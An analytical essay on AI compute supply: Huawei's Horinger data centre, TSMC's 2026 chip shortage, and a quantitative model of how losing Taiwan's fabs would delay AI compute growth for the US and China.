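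Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Cottier and Bye call the world's largest AI data centre by that measure. By 27 November, Colossus 2 had grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and Horinger's percentage had fallen to 5.5%. A fourth AI building at Horinger, expected to open in late December, would bring it back to about 7%.

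Dividing each data center's computing capacity by its power provides a check on the efficiency figures. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2 had about 1,200 in early November, or 2.5 times as many, which is close to the 2.3-fold gap between the CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack. The sixfold gap for the Ascend 950 is larger mainly because it is based on 4-bit performance, where Blackwell is strongest.

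Horinger is about as large as the biggest AI data centre of August 2024, which had 80,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. It has about 35 times the peak computing power of the chips that trained Pangu, although Huawei would need fast links between the site's buildings to use all of it for one model. A Chinese developer with the whole site would be a little over two years behind in hardware. This lag is likely to grow, because the computing power of the largest single site has been doubling every seven months, while Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

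DeepSeek reportedly plans its own site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs (Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026)). They would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the same as Horinger's current total, and would take half of Huawei's 2026 output of that chip.

### What cheap electricity can offset

Huang was right that cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that electricity in some Chinese regions cost $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from a national average of about $91 in 2022. At $56, the extra gigawatt for 675,000 Ascend 950s would cost about $490 million a year, or $2 billion over four years, not counting cooling.

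The chips cost more than the electricity to run them. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for an Ascend and $40,000 for a B300, the Ascends would cost $13.5 billion and the B300s $4 billion. Free electricity would save the Ascends' owner only about $2.4 billion over four years, a quarter of the $9.5 billion difference in price.

China also has enough power for all the AI chips it can make. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would need between 2.2 and 2.7 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. It rejects the common belief, which Huang's argument relied on, that China's data centres are largely empty. Even so, Huawei's chips would take up only about a tenth of the total capacity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026)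 suggests that China's new power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. The plants can help only as fast as China gets more chips, because electricity can't replace missing memory or shorten the time chips spend waiting for one another.

American companies would face the opposite problem if they had to rely on older fabs. With a fixed supply of power, they would lose five-sixths of their 4-bit computing capacity if they replaced B300s with Ascend 950s. They could keep much more of that capacity with their own designs, because the manufacturing process accounts for only a factor of about two in the sixfold gap, and they could still buy Korean memory.

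## How chip supply limits AI today and what losing Taiwan would do

AI companies ran short of chips in 2026 even though Taiwan's fabs were running at full capacity. The shortage shows which inputs the companies cannot easily replace and gives a starting point for estimating what would happen if most of those fabs stopped.

### The shortage of 2026

In 2024 and 2025, electricity for data centres was usually the limit on new computing capacity. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, argues that chip production has since become the tightest limit. TSMC used about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025. Since late that year it has used nearly all of it, and sometimes more than 100%, partly by putting off maintenance. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028, and booked its fourth Arizona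 fab before construction began.

Even the largest buyers could not get enough supply. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and got none. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from 4 million chips to 3 million.

The best evidence of a chip shortage is the price of renting old chips, because it shows what customers paid, while executives can exaggerate a shortage. The price of renting an H100 would normally fall every year as better chips arrive, but by spring 2026 it was higher than it had been several years earlier. The hourly price of the newer B200 also rose, from about $4.40 in January to $5.04 in mid-March.

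TSMC's own statements need more caution, because a shortage helps it charge more. Li (2026) reports in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* that TSMC plans to raise wafer prices in 2027. Customers also have a reason to ask for more than they need. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, buyers placed duplicate orders, and manufacturers who believed them built too much. According to TSMC's transcript, Wei told investors in July that every customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand, and 张 reports that it has sent teams to check on construction and power supplies at American data centres.

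TSMC still had more demand than it could supply, and it has pushed back its forecast of when supply will catch up. In April 2026, Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027. By October, the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean report on its earnings call. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, describes Wei as less certain. He said the gap was still large, but he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

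That autumn, investors doubted whether AI companies could keep paying for so much construction, and Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day of the call. In late November, TSMC's Cliff Hou answered similar worries by saying short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported that advanced capacity was still short.

It is less clear that wafers in particular were the limit. Wei said in January that they were, but in March OpenAI's Brad Lightcap said the bottleneck was memory, and a shortage of packaging reportedly caused the cut to Google's forecast. All three were scarce, and which one ran out first for each company depended on what it had ordered in advance.

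AI companies face a wafer shortage even though Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers used only about 11% of 3 nm- and 5 nm-class wafers in 2024 and 2025. This is partly because the newest AI chips have moved to 3 nm, where phone makers already had large orders. CNAS adds that TSMC reserves capacity for dependable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case demand for AI collapses. AI companies therefore can't get all the wafers they want just by outbidding phone makers.

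### TSMC's investment and the delay before it produces chips

The shortage stems from TSMC's lower capital spending in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT appeared. Stratechery's figures imply that TSMC spent about $30 billion in 2024. It plans to spend roughly twice that in 2026, and analysts' forecasts for 2027 range from $75 billion to $90 billion, according to 张.

But most of this money will produce no chips for years. Wei said in January that spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, because a fab takes two to three years to build. He hoped the shortage would ease in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC mainly has to get more wafers from its existing fabs. Thompson blames the shortage on the company's caution, but even if TSMC had decided in early 2023 to build many more fabs, few would have started production before 2025 or 2026.

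TSMC told investors in October that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. But Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. AI companies achieved this growth by taking a larger share of TSMC's wafers and getting more computing out of each one.

The share can't rise much further. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while phones brought in 21%. If AI companies took over everything TSMC makes for phones, the category would grow by only about 31%:

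(68 + 21) ÷ 68 ≈ 1.31

They could also take capacity from other products in the category, such as PC processors, but data centres need more general-purpose processors too. Further growth increasingly depends on better chips and new fabs. TSMC expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, so the leading edge will grow much faster than the company as a whole.

### How companies divide scarce chips

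AI developers use the same chips to train models, run experiments and serve users, so a shortage forces them to choose. They can limit how much customers use a model, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product.

In March 2026, Anthropic made users of its Claude models reach their five-hour usage limits sooner during weekday peak hours, but left the weekly limits unchanged. This pushes some work into quieter hours, when chips might otherwise be idle, so the company can serve more people with the same hardware. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in November 2025 that his company was limiting use of its products and holding back features and models because it lacked computing power.

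Research teams feel the shortage too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's most intense internal conversations were about how to allocate computing power, because employees' productivity depended directly on it. By an earlier Epoch AI estimate, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to serving users and most of the rest to research and experiments. That split may have changed as the number of users has grown. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

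TSMC has to choose which customers get its advanced capacity, and chip designers have to choose which chips to make with their share. Nvidia and Apple still get most of that capacity, but Amazon's chip unit has gained more 3 nm wafers, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). When Nvidia's H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, it moved the TSMC capacity to Rubin, which American companies had already ordered. CNAS concludes that every chip sent to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. This is broadly right for memory and packaging, which the H200 and Rubin share. It is less true for wafers, because the H200 uses a 4 nm-class process and Rubin a 3 nm one, although TSMC is converting some 5 nm machines to 3 nm.

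The leading AI developers can also grow by taking capacity from other users. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing isn't used by the top laboratories. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. If no new chips arrived, a developer with 10% of the world's AI chips could still quadruple its computing power by buying or renting another 30% of the world's chips. A loss of new chips would therefore hit smaller companies and other users first, as long as the leading developers could pay.

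### A simple model of losing Taiwan

The effect of a cut-off depends on how large new output is compared with the chips already installed. In the latest year Epoch AI has measured, the world's installed compute grew by a factor of 2.6. If growth continues at that rate, new output over the next year will add 1.6 times the compute installed at the start of that year.

If Taiwan's fabs stop on the first day of that year and a tenth of the expected output survives elsewhere, new chips add 0.16 and the total reaches 1.16 after a year. If surviving output then doubles every year, the next three years add 0.32, 0.64 and 1.28, bringing the total to 1.48, 2.12 and 3.40. The total passes 2.6 about three and a half years after the cut-off, compared with one year if there had been no cut-off, a delay of about two and a half years.

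For any surviving share s, the installed total after n years is

total = 1 + 1.6 × s × (2ⁿ − 1)

Setting the total to 2.6 gives the number of years needed to reach it:

n = log₂(1 + 1 ÷ s)

| Share of new output that survives | Total after one year | Years to reach 2.6 | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.03 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 1.08 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 1.16 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 1.32 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
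| 30% | 1.48 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The table shows the delay for one milestone, and the gap keeps growing after it. If normal growth had continued for three and a half years, the total would have reached about 27. Developers with a tenth of the output would then have about a tenth of the compute they had expected. This probably overstates the loss, because growth was already slowing. Epoch AI estimates that growth has averaged about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but was 2.6 times in the latest year.

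The assumption that surviving output doubles every year matters as much as the share that survives. With a tenth of the output and no growth, reaching 2.6 would take ten years. It would take 4.4 years if output grew by half each year, and 2.8 years if it tripled each year. Doubling is ambitious for fabs alone, but better chip designs would help. Bill Dally's figures for Nvidia imply that improvements outside the manufacturing process have multiplied performance by about 1.86 a year. If that continued, outside fabs would need only about 8% more wafers each year to double their computing output.

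### How much output would survive

A tenth is a generous assumption for a cut-off in early 2027. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the total grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach about 40 million in January 2027 and increase by another 64 million over the following year.

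TSMC's first Arizona fab, with 5,000 wafers a month for Blackwell, would supply only 3% of those. That is 1.9 million H100-equivalents a year, about as much computing power as Google's TPUs added in the third quarter of 2026. If the fab makes 20,000 wafers a month and the US government gave them all to AI companies, the share would be about 12%.

Those dies would still need packaging, and Amkor's Arizona plant isn't due to start production until early 2028. The surviving supply of leading GPUs in 2027 could therefore be close to zero, however many dies Phoenix made. If a lack of packaging stopped all supply for a year, and the path with a tenth of the output began only then, the world would take about four and a half years to reach 2.6.

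Intel's packaging and Samsung's Groq chips might add a little supply. Huawei and other Chinese designers would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at their 2026 rate, less than 2% of the expected total, and Chinese companies would buy nearly all of them.

By 2029 or 2030, the new plants in Arizona and Texas should increase the share of chip supply that would survive the loss of Taiwan. That share could plausibly reach 20% or 30% if the plants keep to schedule and designers have already adapted their chips to them. But Taiwan is expanding too, so the share will rise only if output elsewhere grows faster than Taiwan's.

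The timing of a conflict therefore matters a great deal. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online forum post, cites odds from the forecasting site Manifold: 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These odds are rough and somewhat old. If they are right, more than half of the risk before 2030 falls by the end of 2027, while AI companies have almost nowhere outside Taiwan to package GPUs.

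### What the model leaves out

Some installed chips would fail, and there would be few replacements. If 5% failed each year, an illustrative rate, and a tenth of the output survived, the world would take about two months longer to reach 2.6. Owners would have good reason to keep old chips running. Meta has already extended the planned lifetime of some older data centres because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

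Chips already on their way to customers would reduce the impact in the first months. At normal growth, installed compute rises by about 17% every two months. If two months' worth of finished chips had left Taiwan before the cut-off, they would add as much compute as a year of surviving output in the model. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since some chips wait in Taiwan for testing or assembly into servers.

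Phone and PC makers could also give up capacity outside Taiwan. Apple's orders seem to take between 7,000 and 14,000 wafers a month in Arizona. Those wafers could hold the dies for 2.7 million to 5.4 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 4% to 8% of the output expected for 2027. This capacity is part of the Arizona total, so the 12% already includes it. Capacity at Samsung and Intel would help only after AI companies moved their designs there.

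Better algorithms would reduce the delay most. If they halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, developers' useful computing power would normally grow 5.2-fold in a year (2.6 × 2). If a cut-off left only a tenth of the output, it would still reach about 2.3 times its starting level after one year and 5.9 times after two (1.48 × 4). Developers would achieve a normal year's growth less than a year late, instead of two and a half years late.

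This is probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips to discover and test better algorithms. If progress in algorithms slowed along with chip supply, the delay would be between the two figures.

### Training would suffer before existing services did

A cut-off would leave existing data centres running, so people could keep using the models they already had, but developers would lose room to grow. Suppose a developer uses half its chips for users and half for training and research. After a year with a tenth of the normal new supply, it has 1.16 times its original computing power. If user demand has grown 2.6 times, meeting it would take 1.3 times the original total (0.5 × 2.6), so the developer would have to limit use even if it stopped all training and research.

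If a company kept the amount for users fixed, it would have 0.66 left for training and research, about a third more than before. In practice it would probably raise prices for users and keep some of the gain for research. Rental prices in 2026 suggest that customers would pay much more before giving up AI services.

Developers could still train larger models for a while by pooling existing chips. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the world total of 40 million. A training run could use several such sites, although the links between them would slow it down. The American government could also direct rival companies' chips to one project. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post that models an invasion, assumes that this would multiply the leading American developer's computing power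 by 2.5. That increase is almost as large as a normal year's growth in the world's AI computing power, but the government could make it only once, and the rival companies would lose the use of their chips.

### Blockade, damage and temporary closure

The model assumes that Taiwan's output never comes back. A short closure would reduce chip supply far less, though by more than the output of the days lost, as the October explosion at Intel's Israeli fab showed. If a sudden power failure ruined every wafer in progress and the fabs stayed closed for three months, AI companies could go eight months without new chips, because each chip takes about five months to make. If engineers could stop the machines safely and save the wafers, the gap would be closer to three months. In either case, the fabs could then return to roughly their earlier output.

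A blockade could stop production without damaging any fabs. Finished chips are light enough to send by air, but Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its fabs need a steady supply of foreign chemicals and spare parts. A blockade of a few months would resemble a temporary closure. Over several years, TSMC couldn't maintain its machines properly or bring in new ones, so the loss would resemble the one in the model.

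Destroying the fabs would do the most lasting harm. TSMC would need new buildings and thousands of machines, and suppliers are already struggling to meet demand. An analyst on TSMC's July call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion of its 2028 capacity to make EUV machines. ASML could send the machines it had planned for Taiwan to fabs elsewhere, which would help those fabs expand. But those would be only a few years' deliveries, while Taiwan's fabs hold machines ASML has delivered over many years.

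The fate of TSMC's engineers could matter as much as that of its buildings. If many could move to Arizona or Japan, they could help raise yields and develop new processes there.

### Why published estimates range from 20 months to 15 years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates of the delay. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years."

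The two estimates seem to describe different losses. Catching up with TSMC is mainly a matter of technology, and 20 months is plausible for that, since Samsung and Intel already have 2 nm-class processes in volume production. But a rival that matched TSMC's quality would still need enough fabs to replace TSMC's output, and AI companies would have to redesign their chips. Moving a large chip to another foundry takes roughly 28 months, so a company that had not started before the cut-off would still be waiting for its chips after 20 months.

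The 15-year estimate was made in 2022 and covers the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its materials suppliers. It assumes that replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars and that engineers elsewhere would have to relearn much of what TSMC's staff know. These assumptions make it reasonable to expect a full recovery to take more than a few years. TSMC built its capacity over decades, and even with all its current staff it needs five to seven years for a new process.

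The fall to early 2000s levels is harder to believe. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad make far more advanced chips than the whole world could in 2002, when nobody could make a 7 nm chip. Output would fall that far only if these fabs stopped too, presumably because they lacked materials from Taiwan, and that dependence is unproven.

The estimate also leaves out events since 2022, including some of the relearning, which has already happened at TSMC's Arizona site. AI companies would outbid most other customers for the remaining capacity, so AI could recover well before the rest of the electronics industry.

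Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of a few years is closer to the model's result, although they were forecasting transformative AI, not installed compute. For a permanent loss of Taiwan in 2027, a hardware delay of three to five years is a reasonable estimate, because packaging would limit even the small surviving output. If the loss came around 2030 and the planned plants were open, one to three years would be more likely.

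### Would the United States or China lose more?

The United States would lose far more chips than China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. If those shares applied to a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about 29 million and China 4 million. In a normal year, the United States would add another 46 million, nearly all of which depend on Taiwan.

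China would probably keep producing chips. At the 2026 rate of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, its stock would grow by about 28% in the first year. If the United States received no new chips, its stock would fall from about 7 times China's to 5.6 times. If China's output then doubled every year and the United States still received none, China would catch up after about four and a half years.

That path favours China by assuming that Huawei's output doubles every year and that American companies get no new chips for four years. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei would make only slightly more computing power in 2028 than in 2026. American companies would still get some new chips. If Arizona's 5,000 wafers a month became finished Blackwell GPUs and that output also doubled every year, the United States would add more computing power each year than China, and China would never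 catch up.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is more pessimistic about America's lead. It models a fictional American company that starts with about nine times the computing power of its fictional Chinese rival. After an invasion in November 2026, the American company's supply of new computing power falls to an eighteenth of its previous level. By late 2028, the Chinese company has matched the American one's total number of calculations, even though the American company has taken over other rivals' chips.

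The result depends on the assumption that the Chinese company's computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, regardless of the war. Yet according to the same post, an invasion would leave both countries with only their own chips. Chinese chip production couldn't support that growth, because Huawei has needed TSMC dies and Korean memory even to reach its current volume.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its advantage because China depends on Taiwan as well. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling China chips and work harder to prevent smuggling. It could also cut Chinese developers off from the American data centres they still rent. China would then have to rely on SMIC and its own memory makers, while the United States could probably still buy memory from South Korea.

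This advantage depends on the war not spreading to other fabs. SMIC's plants are within range of American weapons, and China could launch cyberattacks on plants in Arizona. The war could also draw in South Korea or disrupt its shipping, which would cut off most of the world's HBM. If neither side could make many new chips, the United States would still have more chips already installed, as long as its data centres survived.

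A negotiated settlement could weaken America's position more than the destruction of the fabs would. China might blockade Taiwan or seize its outlying islands, then offer to end the crisis in return for access to TSMC's chips or ASML's machines. American leaders facing a severe shortage might accept, especially if they didn't expect AI to become much more powerful. The United States would then recover most of its chip supply, but China would gain advanced chips or machines that export controls had kept from it.
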